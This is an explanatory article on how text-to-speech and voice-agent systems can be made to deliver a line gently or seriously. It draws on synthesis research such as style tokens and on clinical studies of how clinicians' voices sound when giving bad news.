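# Controlling emotion and style in synthesized speech: which interfaces can set a gentle or serious delivery

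## What lies between a decision about tone and the speech a listener hears?

In text-to-speech synthesis, a computer turns written text into speech. Systems that do this, called synthesizers, provide the voices for phone assistants, audiobooks, navigation devices and chatbots. For decades, people usually complained that synthesizers sounded like machines. Current ones mostly sound like people, and developers now worry more about how they say things. A careful, kind sentence can still sound cheerful, flat or theatrical.

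A clinic's phone assistant might have to say, "Your results are back, and the doctor would like to see you today." The words do not reveal whether the results are good or bad. A bright reading suggests good news, which would be cruel if the news is bad. A flat reading would sound mechanical, and a hushed, heavy one might frighten the patient before the doctor has said anything. The clinic probably wants either a gentle delivery (calm, soft, unhurried speech that sounds kind) or a serious one (steady speech that is not cheerful, playful, harsh or commanding).

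Delivery here means the way a speaker says a line, including both prosody and voice quality. Voice quality covers features such as breathiness and tension. Prosody is the pitch, loudness, timing and pausing of speech. Skerry-Ryan, Battenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards End-to-End Prosody Transfer for Expressive Speech Synthesis with Tacotron*, define prosody as the variation that remains in a recording after accounting for the speech sounds, the speaker's identity and the recording conditions. Their example is "The cat sat on the mat." A speaker answering where the cat sat may stress "mat", and a speaker who is unsure may let the pitch rise at the end. The text is the same in both cases, so text alone does not determine the speech.

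Two scales help describe the emotion in a delivery. Arousal is how activated a speaker sounds, and valence is how positive or negative they sound. Rage and delight are both high in arousal but far apart in valence. Sadness and contentment also differ in valence, though both are fairly low in arousal. Researchers often treat the two scales as coordinates. *CoCoEmo* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this to measure how far the emotion in a voice is from the emotion in its words.

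### From a caller's question to a spoken answer

The common design for a spoken assistant is a chain of three models. A speech recognizer turns the caller's audio into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesizer turns the reply into audio. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). *X-Talk* (2025), a paper on modular dialogue systems, describes most current chained systems as still keeping to these rigid stages. LiveKit, which makes software for building voice agents and so has an interest in the matter, calls the chain the right default for most production agents because developers can swap any stage and can log and inspect the text that passes between stages.

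That text is also where information disappears, and this happens at both ends of the language model.

The speech recognizer transcribes the caller's words but discards the tone of voice, so a frightened "Have my results come?" and a bored one produce the same transcript. The language model's reply then reaches the synthesizer as plain text. Even if the model correctly inferred from the conversation that the caller was frightened, the synthesizer would not receive that inference unless the developer had built a way to pass it on. The interfaces in later sections provide a way to do this, but they do not recover the tone lost in transcription.

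A synthesizer given no instructions still produces speech with a particular pitch and pace. Aylett, Clark and colleagues point out in *Building and Designing Expressive Speech Synthesis* that even a default or neutral voice has an accent, a style, an emotion and an intonation, so a developer who ignores these accepts someone else's choices. In practice, they often come from the training recordings. Wang, Stanton and colleagues (2018) observed in *Style Tokens* that many synthesizers learn an average of the prosody in their data, which makes speech less expressive, especially in long passages.

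Listeners can hear the difference when a system gives the synthesizer an emotion to express. In *EmoNews*, Matsuura, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025) built a news assistant in which an extra model reads the finished reply, infers an emotion and passes it to the synthesizer. People rated the fit of the spoken emotion at 4.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for a version that spoke in a default tone. The size of this difference should be treated with some caution, because the study compared only ten conversations with each version and the two versions used different synthesizers.

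It is less clear how much it matters that prosody is lost when the user's speech is transcribed. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) compared strong text models of late 2025, working from transcripts, with models that took in the audio itself. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 performed well against most of the audio models, though they did not outperform every Gemini model. The paper suggests that a capable language model can partly infer a speaker's emotional state from the wording and the surrounding dialogue. For example, "I've been up all night about this" conveys worry even without prosody.

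### Models that produce speech directly

The alternative is to remove the intermediate text by using a speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and puts out audio with no separate recognizer or synthesizer. Some of these models wait for the user to finish a turn. Others, such as OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, are full-duplex, meaning they can listen and speak at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, developers shape tone, pace and conversational style through the system prompt, the standing instructions they give the model before a conversation begins.

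One might expect this design to settle the problem of tone, since nothing forces the voice through a transcript. The evidence is more mixed than that. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) is a study of what speech language models do with the audio they take in. In both models under test, the acoustic information was present in the internal activations and the models largely failed to use it. When the researchers erased the text information from those activations, performance collapsed to near zero. When they erased the acoustic information from one of the models, Ultravox, its result on a natural-speech task fell by only 3.1%. (Their method finds only information that the model stores in a linear form, so it could miss some.)

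Adding speech to a language model can also weaken its language ability. *TASTE2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mini-Omni keeps 29.7% of its underlying text model's benchmark accuracy, Moshi keeps 83.1%, and the paper's own system keeps 98.2%. That system attaches one vector of acoustic information to each piece of text, which keeps the sequence short. Its explicit control over delivery was still uneven. It could learn to speak fast on request under every training strategy tested, but its control over emotion depended on the strategy, and its control over the other attributes stayed weak.

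A more basic obstacle for the clinic is that speech-to-speech models follow instructions but do not read out an exact script, as LiveKit notes. If a doctor has approved the exact wording of the sentence about the results, a chained system can guarantee that wording, unlike a speech-to-speech model. This is one reason to expect separate synthesizers to stay in use, and most of the research on controlling delivery concerns them.

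### Inside the synthesizer

Many current synthesizers work in two stages. First, a speech language model, similar to the language models behind chatbots, predicts a sequence of audio tokens. Each token is an entry in a fixed codebook of short sound patterns, much as a text token is an entry in a vocabulary of word pieces. A decoder then turns the tokens into sound.

*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthesizer of the same name whose codebook has 59,049 entries. One second of speech takes 12.5 tokens, so each token covers 80 milliseconds. If the line about the results lasts four seconds, the speech language model produces 50 tokens for it. The decoder, a flow-matching model, starts from random noise and turns it in small steps into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. A vocoder then converts the spectrogram into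 a waveform that a loudspeaker can play.

Wang and colleagues, in *CoCoEmo*, write the same process as three functions. Let *x* be the text and *c* whatever describes the wanted delivery, such as a reference recording or an emotion description. Then

- *z* = *f*(*x*, *c*), where *f* is the speech language model and *z* the sequence of audio tokens;
- *m* = *h*(*z*, *c*), where *h* is the flow-matching decoder and *m* the spectrogram;
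- *y* = *g*(*m*), where *g* is the vocoder and *y* the finished audio.

The control input *c* appears twice, so either stage could set the tone. To find out which does, *CoCoEmo* gave an emotional reference to the speech language model and a neutral one to the decoder, then did the reverse, and compared the resulting speech across five conditions (anger, sadness, happiness, surprise and neutral). Its main measure is a concordance coefficient, which equals 1 when two contours coincide and falls towards 0 as they diverge. A low value means that the emotions came out sounding different from one another.

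| Which stage received the emotional reference | Concordance of pitch | Concordance of loudness | Spread of speaking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech language model | 0.109 | 0.308 | 0.691 |
| Flow-matching decoder | 0.305 | 0.737 | 0.518 |

When only the decoder received the emotion, the loudness contours of an angry and a sad reading largely overlapped. The speech language model is the main source of emotional prosody, at least in CosyVoice2, the synthesizer under test. "Main" seems the right word, since the gap in speaking rate is modest and a pitch concordance of 0.305 is far from identical. The result fits the design, in which the number of tokens fixes how long a line lasts, so a slower reading has to begin in the stage that produces the tokens. If a request for gentleness reaches only the decoder, many of the relevant choices have already been made.

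Designs vary. The *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large model that predicts one token per time step, which determines the content and coarse prosody. A much smaller network then adds nine tokens of acoustic detail to each step. In Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, the speech language model also predicts tokens, but the decoder works from the model's internal states because they carry information about prosody and instructions that the tokens can lose. Xiang and colleagues also list synthesizers that generate a whole utterance in parallel and others that don't use discrete tokens. They judge that each approach has trade-offs and that none is best in every case.

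A style embedding is a vector of numbers, fed to the synthesizer, that represents a way of speaking. The numbers are computed rather than written by hand. In the system of Skerry-Ryan and colleagues, a network computes 128 of them from a recording, and the synthesizer then speaks new text with similar prosody.

### Four ways to ask, and where each one enters

Before neural synthesizers, developers控制led delivery with SSML (Speech Synthesis Markup Language), a set of tags that set the rate, pitch or emphasis of a stretch of text, and to some extent they still do. Aylett and colleagues call SSML very useful, but note that the standard doesn't specify how a synthesizer should carry out a tag, so the same markup can sound different, or do nothing, on another system. The developer can ask for "slow" but also has to know independently which mixture of rate, pitch and pauses makes a voice sound kind.

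Four newer interfaces let the developer, or a language model, ask for something closer to the delivery itself.

- Global style tokens are a small bank of style vectors that a synthesizer learns from recordings without style labels, and a weighted mixture of them forms a style embedding. The embedding enters inside the synthesizer, where the design of Wang and colleagues, in *Style Tokens*, adds it to the network's internal representation of every piece of the text.
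- An emotion label is a word from a fixed list, such as "sad", and an intensity setting is a number or grade that determines how strongly the synthesizer should express it. Both enter between the language model and the synthesizer, as in the news assistant of Matsuura and colleagues, which passes along one of five labels, though without an intensity.
- A style prompt is an instruction in ordinary language, separate from the spoken text, that describes the delivery. It enters alongside the reply at the start of synthesis, and Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, for one, accepts descriptions of role, emotion, speaking style, rate, timbre and accent.
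- An audio tag is a cue such as [whispers] inside the text to be spoken. It enters with the words themselves, and because the speech language model meets it at a definite position in the sequence, it can apply to a single phrase, which is how the *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* explains its localized control.

Any of these can carry a request for a gentle or serious reading of the line about the results. A developer can set the request once for all calls, or a planner, meaning a language model that decides the delivery before any audio is made, can set it line by line. Chen and colleagues point out that a model that renders a delivery on request has not shown that it can choose one when the user doesn't specify any. If the clinic's line comes out cheerful, the planner may have specified the wrong delivery or the synthesizer may have failed to produce the right one, and these faults need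 different fixes.

### Why a transcript check passes every reading

Developers of chained systems usually put their safeguards on the text. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends the chained design for this purpose, because the application can store the transcript, run policy checks, and generate speech only once it has an approved answer. The clinic's line would easily be approved, since it is accurate and polite and discloses nothing. But approval happens before any audio exists, so it can't cover how the line is delivered.

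Checking the finished audio does not help much. A developer can run it through a speech recognizer and compare the result with the intended text, as researchers routinely do to measure word error rate, the number of recognition errors relative to the length of the text. But the bright, flat, hushed and gentle readings should all come back as the same thirteen words, with an error rate of zero. The recognizer discards prosody here for the same reason that it discarded the caller's fear at the start of the pipeline.

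Direct speech models do not start from an approved text, and their published safety tests also focus on content. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) scores responses in categories such as emotional reliance and sexual content. It describes live checks on what the user says and what the model generates, but reports no score for tone of voice.

A misfire occurs when the synthesizer ignores a control input, exaggerates it, misplaces it or realizes it as something else. A speech recognizer's transcript can expose a misfire that changes the words it recognizes. If the synthesizer reads an audio tag aloud, the patient hears the word "whispers" in the middle of a sentence about test results, and the word appears in the transcript. An exaggerated style can also slur the speech until the recognizer mistakes the words. But if the synthesizer reads the sentence clearly and fluently in a wrongly cheerful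 tone, the transcript does not show the error.

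## What does a gentle or serious delivery sound like?

A developer needs a description of the right reading before they can call one wrong. The working definitions of gentle and serious are enough for a human reader, but a synthesizer produces pitch, loudness and timing, so the description needs to cover those. Clinicians say difficult things to patients every day, and a few researchers have measured how they sound when they do.

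### Measurements from clinics

The study closest to the clinic's phone call is *Voice analysis during bad news discussion in oncology* (McHenry, Parker and colleagues, 2011), which analysed recordings of 12 clinicians talking with cancer patients. Three specialists read the transcripts and agreed on which passages delivered bad news, such as a failed treatment, and which were neutral, such as "they are waiting for us". The researchers then compared at least 30 seconds of each kind of speech for every clinician.

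Averaged across the clinicians, speaking rate fell from about 196 words per minute in the neutral passages to about 164 in the bad news, and mean pitch fell from about 165 hertz to 155, roughly one semitone. Both differences were statistically significant but modest. The clinic's thirteen-word line would last about 4.8 seconds at the slower rate instead of 4.0. The clinicians varied widely. One slowed from 249 words per minute to 143, another slowed only from 200 to 196, and two sped up (the paper's abstract reports only one).

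To find out whether listeners notice, the researchers filtered the recordings to make the words unintelligible but keep the melody and pace. Twenty-seven graduate students in communication disorders then rated each voice from 1 to 7. The average rating for "caring" rose from 3.42 in the neutral passages to 3.66 in the bad news, and "competent" rose from 4.0 to 4.2. "Sympathetic" rose from 3.5 to 3.8, but this increase fell just short of statistical significance.

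These effects are small. The gain in "caring" is about a seventh of a standard deviation, and the test treated 324 pairs of ratings as independent although they came from only 27 people. Listeners heard no significant difference for half of the clinicians. One woman barely changed her pitch or rate but still sounded more caring when the news was bad, so some other feature of her speech must have mattered.

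Loudness probably doesn't explain the result, because the researchers had evened it out before the test. Some separate evidence suggests that loudness matters, though. McHenry and colleagues cite an experiment in which therapists lowered their loudness, pitch and rate together during relaxation training. Highly anxious patients rated the modified voices as more relaxing, and their muscle tension fell.

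Pauses are harder to characterize because the oncology study divided the number of words by the total time, which doesn't separate slow articulation from longer gaps. In *Silence in Conversations About Advancing Pediatric Cancer*, one oncologist waits 8 seconds while a parent cries, says "I'm sorry", and then waits another 37 seconds. A phone assistant can't copy this, since a caller will assume after 37 seconds of silence that the line has dropped. But it can pause briefly after the difficult part of a sentence.

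*Surgeons' tone of voice* (Ambady, LaPlante and colleagues, 2002) suggests that a low voice can also have a bad effect. The study used 10-second clips from routine visits with 57 surgeons, 36 of whom had a history of two or more malpractice claims. Some students rated the clips with the words filtered out and others rated them with the words left in, so the researchers could look for an association between tone and claims after controlling for what the surgeons had said.

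The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no association. The ratio for a dominant tone was 2.74 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 6.43), so surgeons who sounded more dominant were more likely to have a history of claims. The ratio for a concerned or anxious tone was 0.46 (0.21 to 1.01), which suggests the opposite association but is only borderline significant. Warmth showed no clear association, but its interval (0.18 to 7.01) is too wide to rule out a strong one in either direction. The claims came before the recordings, so the study can't show that tone caused them, though the researchers think a lawsuit is unlikely to make a surgeon sound more dominant.

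Ambady and colleagues describe a dominant voice as deep, loud, moderately fast and clearly articulated. The oncology clinicians also lowered their pitch when they gave bad news, but listeners found them slightly more caring. A developer who asks only for a lower pitch could therefore get either a caring voice or a dominant one. Loudness and pace probably do more to separate the two.

### A working profile

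None of these researchers asked listeners to rate speech as "gentle" or "serious", so the profile below is an inference from their measurements and the two working definitions. The column for a serious delivery is less certain because it depends mostly on what the voice has to avoid.

| | Gentle delivery | Serious delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | A little below the voice's usual level, moving smoothly | Near the usual level, with little movement |
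| Loudness | Soft | Ordinary |
| Rate | Perhaps 10 to 20% slower than usual | Usual or slightly slower |
| Pauses | Slightly longer, above all after the main point | Regular, between clauses |
| Arousal | Low | Low to moderate |
| Valence | Mildly positive | Near neutral |

All the entries are relative to the voice in use. For example, a pitch of 155 hertz would be high for most of the men in the oncology study and low for all the women.

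Arousal and valence don't capture how much in control a speaker sounds, which matters for the clinic. Some researchers add a third scale, dominance, to describe this. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, use all three scales to measure how far a voice departs from its words. A serious voice and a commanding one may have similar arousal and fairly similar valence, but they should differ in dominance.

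### Why sadness, calm and sternness are poor substitutes

Collections of emotional speech often use a short list of basic emotions that includes neither gentleness nor seriousness: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. These are feelings, whereas gentleness is a way of treating the listener and seriousness is a way of treating the subject. A nurse can be gentle while passing on good news, or while privately annoyed. But a developer whose synthesizer accepts only a fixed list of labels has to pick the one closest to the delivery they want.

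Sadness is probably the emotion that sounds most like a gentle delivery. In *Emotional tones of voice affect the acoustics and perception of Mandarin tones*, sad speech had longer syllables than speech in any other emotion. Earlier research also links sadness with lower pitch, though not always strongly. A synthesizer set to "sad" might therefore get the timing of a gentle delivery about right.

A mournful "Your results are back" implies bad news. Patients may also respond better to a more positive voice. *What can clinicians do to improve outcomes across psychiatric treatments* describes a study in which patients were more likely to attend their next appointment when the psychiatrist's tone had been more positive.

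Asking for a calm voice is safer and may sometimes be all the clinic needs. But "calm" mainly describes arousal, and a calm voice can also sound indifferent. The surgeons who sounded less concerned were more likely to have a history of claims. Asking for "concerned" is also risky, because concern and anxiety sound so alike that Ambady and colleagues scored them together. In the clips without words, ratings for anxiety also correlated at 0.83 with those for hostility. A synthesizer that overdoes concern might well sound nervous, or even unfriendly.

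A stern delivery, like a serious one, lacks cheerfulness, but it also sounds dominant. In a loud, deep, brisk voice, "the doctor would like to see you today" sounds like an order.

### When the words and the voice disagree

The clinic's line is worded almost neutrally, so most of its emotion comes from the voice. In other lines, such as an apology or a congratulation, the words also express emotion, and listeners have to combine what they hear in the words with what they hear in the voice.

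Researchers use the Test for Rating of Emotions in Speech (T-RES) to study how listeners judge emotion from a speaker's words and tone of voice. An actress speaks sentences whose words are angry, fearful, happy, sad or neutral, and she speaks sentences of each kind in each of those five tones, so a listener might hear "I got first place" in an angry voice. Listeners rate from 1 to 6 how strongly they agree that the speaker is angry, fearful, sad or happy.

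*Age-Related Differences in the Perception of Emotion in Spoken Language* (Ben-David, Gal-Rosenblum and colleagues, 2019) reports results from a Hebrew version of the test for 40 younger adults (average age 25) and 40 older adults (average age 70). On average, younger listeners rated an emotion at 4.25 when it was present only in the voice and 2.87 when it was only in the words. Older listeners rated it slightly lower in the voice (3.39) than in the words (3.61). Both groups gave their highest ratings when words and voice expressed the same emotion.

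Listeners also couldn't ignore the words when the researchers told them to rate only the tone of voice, or ignore the tone when told to rate only the words. This effect was slightly larger in the older group. *More than words* (Taitelbaum-Swead et al., 2022) reports that several T-RES studies with more than 180 young listeners found the same effect.

The age difference matters to a clinic because many of its patients are likely to be old. If a synthesizer reads an apology cheerfully, a 25-year-old may hear mostly the cheerfulness, while a 70-year-old may hear a more mixed message. The words and the delivery both matter, since neither can be relied on to make up fully for the other. The exact ratings may not carry over to a phone call, because the actress produced strong, typical versions of each emotion and the participants listened through headphones in a soundproofed booth, at a volume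 adjusted to their hearing. A subtly gentle voice on a poor phone line gives the listener much weaker cues.

Researchers disagree about whether the voice generally outweighs the words. *Neurocognitive Dynamics of Prosodic Salience over Semantics during Explicit and Implicit Processing* found that people reacted faster to emotional prosody than to emotional meaning, and had stronger brain responses to it. *Semantics Outperforms Prosody in Emotional Speech Processing* (2024) concludes that meaning outweighs prosody. It also reviews the earlier disagreement and suggests that culture and experimental design are likely reasons for it. Several studies have found that Western listeners give more weight to words and listeners in Asian countries give more weight to the voice. But the 80 young English speakers in the original T-RES experiment relied more on the voice.

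Jing and Laban add that people find it hard to judge whether words and voice conflict, so a developer running a listening test might do better to ask "How does this speaker sound?" than "Does the tone match the words?"

### Natural and appropriate are different questions

Developers often ask listeners how natural a synthesizer sounds, meaning how much it sounds like a person. Appropriateness is whether a person should speak that way in this situation. Every voice in the clinical studies belonged to a real person, so the studies show that a natural voice can be inappropriate. A synthesizer that copied a dominant surgeon's voice exactly should do very well in a test of naturalness, but it could still be wrong for the clinic.

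*Beyond Style* (Lameris, Gustafson and Székely, 2023) describes a similar gap in speech synthesis. It argues that researchers have achieved hyper-realistic speech but still understand too little about the prosody behind pragmatic functions, or what a speaker is doing with an utterance, such as advising or instructing.

Whether a delivery is appropriate also depends on what the speaker wants to achieve. *CAPTivating*, a Riksbankens Jubileumsfond report on a Swedish research project, describes experiments in which researchers varied the speaking rate and vocal effort of a synthetic voice making indirect requests. Both changes affected how polite the voice seemed. Faster speech and greater effort also made listeners more willing to comply, though how much more depended on the speaker.

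"The doctor would like to see you today" is an indirect request, so the slow, soft reading that sounds kindest may be less effective at getting the patient to come in. It isn't clear how a clinic should balance the two, and a single question about overall quality would hide the conflict. A test for this line should at least describe the situation to listeners, then ask separately whether the voice sounds kind, whether it suggests good or bad news, and whether they would come in. A model that scores the audio automatically should also score these separately.

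### How much sympathy is enough

The evidence is mixed on whether more sympathy is always better when the news could be bad. *The Validity of Using Analogue Patients in Practitioner–Patient Communication Research* reviews experiments in which volunteers judged consultations from the patient's position. Emotionally supportive communication was generally associated with more trust and less anxiety. But volunteers who liked social talk in general care did not like it in conversations about bad news, which is evidence against making an assistant chatty and upbeat in those conversations.

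*Tailoring communications to the evolving needs of patients*, a qualitative study of breast cancer patients, found that a calm, composed doctor helped patients manage their anxiety after a diagnosis. Regretful looks consoled some patients but mostly didn't help. Patients wanted sincerity and didn't want to feel like one case among many. Some wanted the doctor to express sympathy openly, but for most a non-verbal sign was enough. These findings concern doctors in the room, who can also use eye contact. A phone assistant has only its voice, so designers may be tempted to make it sound more sympathetic than patients would want.

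People playing the part of an assistant mostly speak with restraint. In *Neutral by Default?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to play a conversational agent and reply aloud to a user who was angry, sad or afraid. Software that classifies emotion in speech most often labelled the replies neutral, then calm or positive. The women's replies varied more than the men's, which stayed close to neutral. The women also spoke more slowly to the sad user than to the frightened one, though this difference was only just significant (p = 0.0415).

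Ma and colleagues recommend a neutral first reply as a safe default, and advise against using one "empathic" voice for every situation. Their recommendation seems sensible but goes a little beyond the data, because they recorded what people chose to say and did not ask distressed listeners what helped. The case for restraint is stronger for the clinic's line, since a very sympathetic voice could alarm listeners instead of soothing them.

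## What can global style tokens control?

Global style tokens were an early way to request a speaking style, such as a gentle reading, from a synthesizer. Wang and colleagues at Google introduced them in their 2018 paper *Style Tokens*, adding them to Tacotron, a synthesizer that predicted a spectrogram from text. The tokens are now mostly of historical interest, but one part of the method, setting the style with a recording, is still in use in 2026.

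The main attraction was that nobody had to label anything. Style labels are expensive, and the people who assign them often disagree.

### From a recording to a style embedding

During training, the synthesizer receives a sentence and must reproduce a recording of someone reading it. The text doesn't specify the pace or melody, so the design adds a second, limited-capacity channel for that information.

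1. A reference encoder, the network that Skerry-Ryan and colleagues designed, compresses the recording into 128 numbers, however long the recording is.
2. An attention module compares these numbers with every style token in a bank and gives each token a score. Most of the experiments used ten tokens, each a vector that starts out random.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
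4. The weighted sum of the tokens is the style embedding, which goes into the synthesizer with the text.

If *e*ᵢ is the score of token *t*ᵢ and there are *k* tokens, the weights and the style embedding *s* are

- *w*ᵢ = exp(*e*ᵢ) / (exp(*e*₁) + … + exp(*e*ₖ))
- *s* = *w*₁ *t*₁ + … + *w*ₖ *t*ₖ

Training adjusts the encoder, the tokens and the synthesizer together, solely to bring the output closer to the recording. A token therefore tends to capture something that varies between recordings and can't be inferred from the text.

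As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are three tokens of two numbers each: A is (0.8, 0.1), B is (−0.6, −0.2) and C is (0.0, 0.7). A nurse records a sentence gently, and the attention module gives the tokens scores of 0, 1.95 and 0.69. The exponentials of these scores are about 1, 7 and 2, which sum to 10, so the weights are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2.

- First number: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.7 × (−0.6) + 0.2 × 0.0 = −0.34
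- Second number: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.01

The synthesizer receives (−0.34, 0.01) along with the clinic's line and reads the line in a style that comes mostly from token B. If training went well, the speech should resemble the nurse's delivery.

### Choosing and scaling a token by hand

A developer can also leave out the recording and insert a single token, multiplied by a number that sets its strength. In the example, multiplying token B by 0.3 gives (−0.18, −0.06).

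Wang and colleagues tested style tokens in a model trained on 147 hours of audiobooks, all read by one narrator in an animated style. One token lowered the pitch, another made it fall over the course of the sentence, and a third sped up the speech. The tokens differed from each other in similar ways on two unrelated sentences, so their effects didn't depend on the text.

Raising the scale from 0.1 to 0.5 made speech faster with the fast token and more animated with an "animated" token. A scale of −0.3 produced slower or calmer speech, which is surprising because the weights are never negative in training. Very large scales could make the speech unintelligible. The evidence consists of spectrograms, pitch curves and audio samples, and the paper has no listening test of how reliably a token produces its effect.

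A developer at the clinic might make the line gentler by giving the animated token a negative scale. The line would probably have less pitch movement, as gentle speech does. But if none of the tokens captured warmth, no scale would add it.

### Copying the style of a recording

The other way to use the model is to give it a recording, as in the nurse example. The recording doesn't need to contain the same words as the new text.

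To test this, Wang and colleagues used each of two narrative-style recordings to set the style of 60 audiobook sentences. Raters compared the results with those of an ordinary Tacotron. With the first recording, they preferred the style-token version 40.6% of the time and the ordinary version 32.9% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. With the second, the figures were 45.0% and 33.1%. Both gains are modest, and the first was borderline significant on one of the two rating scales (p = 0.055). The raters were also comparing quality, so the test doesn't establish how closely the speech matched the style of the recording.

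The tokens had a clearer advantage when the recording and the new text differed in length. In the earlier system of Skerry-Ryan and colleagues, the reference encoder sent its 128 numbers straight to the synthesizer. That system could follow a recording's timing closely, but it failed on a 258-character text when the recorded sentence had 10 or 96 characters, because it compressed the speech toward the recording's duration. The style-token model handled both recordings. It copied the general style less exactly, which is probably what a clinic would want if it used one gentle recording for many lines.

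### Noise can become a style

The method doesn't distinguish a speaker's manner from anything else that varies between recordings. Wang and colleagues exploited this by adding background noise and echo to part of a clean training set. Some tokens came to represent the different kinds of interference, and others represented clean speech. The researchers listened to the tokens, picked a clean one, and used it to synthesize 100 phrases, which listeners rated for naturalness from 1 to 5.

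| Share of training recordings with added noise | Ordinary Tacotron | With a hand-picked clean token |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.82 | 4.08 |
| 75% | 1.82 | 3.99 |
| 90% | 1.61 | 4.03 |
| 95% | 1.35 | 4.00 |

The ordinary model scored about 4.0 when trained only on clean data, so the token recovered nearly all the lost quality. This was the paper's most impressive result, although it concerns sound quality and not emotion.

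In another experiment, the researchers trained a model with 1,024 tokens on 68 hours of TED talks, and different tokens came to represent different speakers. Changing the token in that model would change who seemed to be talking. "Style" in this method can include the microphone, the room and the person, so a token the clinic uses to make a voice softer may also change the apparent speaker or recording conditions.

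### The tokens have no names

A style-token synthesizer takes a token number and a scale, or a set of weights, rather than a word like "gentle". Before a language model can use it to deliver a line gently, someone has to find out which values produce gentle speech, and the only way to do that is to listen.

The precursor to the method already had the naming problem. In *Uncovering Latent Style Factors for Expressive Speech Synthesis*, Wang, Skerry-Ryan and colleagues (2017) trained ten tokens on recordings of a speaker who was mostly neutral but sometimes read jokes and poems or played a game show host. After listening, they described one token as sloppy, another as robotic-sounding and a third as high-pitched. The tokens were hard to judge by ear because the model had learned to rely on mixtures, and forcing it to use only one could make the speech unintelligible.

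Klapsas (2021), in *Word-Level Style Control for Expressive, Non-attentive Speech Synthesis*, ran into the same problem with tokens that set the style of individual words. Klapsas kept the normal mixture and pushed it towards the chosen token by a multiple of how much that token's weight usually varies. Changes of similar size then sounded similarly strong for every token, but the developer still had to know what the chosen token did.

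A token may also change several features of the speech at once. In the audiobook model, a token that lowers pitch could also slow the speech, because the narrator tended to do both together. That combination suits a gentle delivery better than a serious one, and the developer can't separate the two effects by changing the token's scale.

If the developer does find a good setting, it may work only for that trained model, because token 7 might produce gentle speech in one model and fast speech after retraining. A lookup table with the entry "gentle: token 7 at 0.3" would let a language model ask for "gentle", but the table might have to be rebuilt after each retraining. Habib, Mariooryad and colleagues (2019) point out in *Semi-Supervised Generative Modeling for Controllable Speech Synthesis* that repeated training runs of related unsupervised models won't reliably discover the same attributes,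 and that people have to listen at length to identify what each run has learned. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2020) warn in *Interactive Text-to-Speech System via Joint Style Analysis* that chance and the choice of training settings heavily influence how styles separate.

Learning without labels can find emotions. *Deep Encoder-Decoder Models for Unsupervised Learning of Controllable Speech Synthesis* (Henter, Lorenzo-Trueba and colleagues, 2018) tests other unsupervised methods on nearly 17 hours of speech by a Japanese actress in seven styles, one of them calm. One method learned a vector for each recording. The nearest vector was from a different style for only 18 of 1,680 test recordings. In a listening test with 50 people, the unsupervised systems reproduced the emotions about as well as a system trained with labels, or slightly better.

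The task was easier than it would be with ordinary recordings because the actress kept each emotion constant and the researchers chose sentences whose wording was emotionally neutral. To get one fixed setting for "calm", they averaged the vectors of recordings they already knew to be calm. The model learned the styles without labels, but the researchers still needed labels to find a particular style on request.

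### Predicting the style from the text

Stanton, Wang and Skerry-Ryan (2018), in *Predicting Expressive Speaking Style From Text In End-To-End Speech Synthesis*, removed the need to choose a style by training a model to predict it from the text alone. The model learned to do this in two ways, by predicting the weights for the tokens and by predicting the style embedding directly, without the tokens.

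The evaluation used the same audiobook narrator and 260 sentences, with eight ratings for each comparison. Raters preferred speech from predicted weights to speech from an ordinary Tacotron 58.8% of the time, and the reverse 18.6% of the time. The figures for directly predicted embeddings were almost the same, at 57.8% and 17.5%. Both methods produced more varied pitch and avoided the steady fall in pitch that tended to occur through a sentence with the ordinary model.

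Predicting style from the text is a substantial improvement for audiobooks, where the words often reveal the mood and no one wants to set a style for every sentence. It wouldn't help much with the clinic's line, because the same words always get the same predicted style, whatever the results are, and the clinic has no input for requesting a different one. The clinic could try adding a gentler phrase to influence the prediction, but that would change words the doctor had approved.

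The prediction also applies to the whole sentence. *Fine-grained Emotion Strength Transfer, Control and Prediction for Emotional Speech Synthesis* (2020) criticizes text-predicted tokens for this, because it makes finer control of emotion difficult. A clinic couldn't use this method to say "Your results are back" plainly and then ask the patient more softly to come in.

### Using a few labels to fix what tokens mean

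Another fix is to link token weights to named emotions. The simplest way is to average the weights that a trained model produces for recordings of each emotion. *Emotional speech synthesis with rich and granularized control* (Um, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that these weights do cluster by emotion, but that the clusters are so spread out that an average represents them poorly. Choosing weights close to the target emotion's cluster and far from the others made the emotions clearer, although it made little difference for happiness.

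Wu, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Emotional Speech Synthesis Using Style Tokens and Semi-Supervised Training*, built the names into the training. They used exactly four tokens, one each for neutral, happy, sad and angry, and added a second term to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

total loss = reconstruction error on all recordings + label error on the labelled recordings

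The label error is the cross-entropy, which for a recording with a known emotion equals −log(*w*), where *w* is the weight on the correct token. For a sad recording, the error is about 0.1 if the sad token has a weight of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the weight is only 0.1. Training therefore increases the sad token's weight for recordings labelled sad, and tends to increase it for unlabelled recordings that sound similar.

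The researchers had about four and a half hours of speech from one woman. With labels on 2% of the training recordings, the model did not give the angry token the largest weight for any of the 30 angry test recordings. With labels on 5%, or about 150 sentences, it gave the correct token the largest weight for 118 of all 120 test recordings. Twelve listeners identified the intended emotion in the synthesized speech 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a model trained with every label.

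So a small number of labels can make tokens dependable, but none of the four dependable tokens is gentle. Listeners recognized the sad token every time, so the neutral one would be safer for the clinic. A developer could also mix the two, perhaps with weights of 0.8 for neutral and 0.2 for sad, but Wu and colleagues didn't test mixtures.

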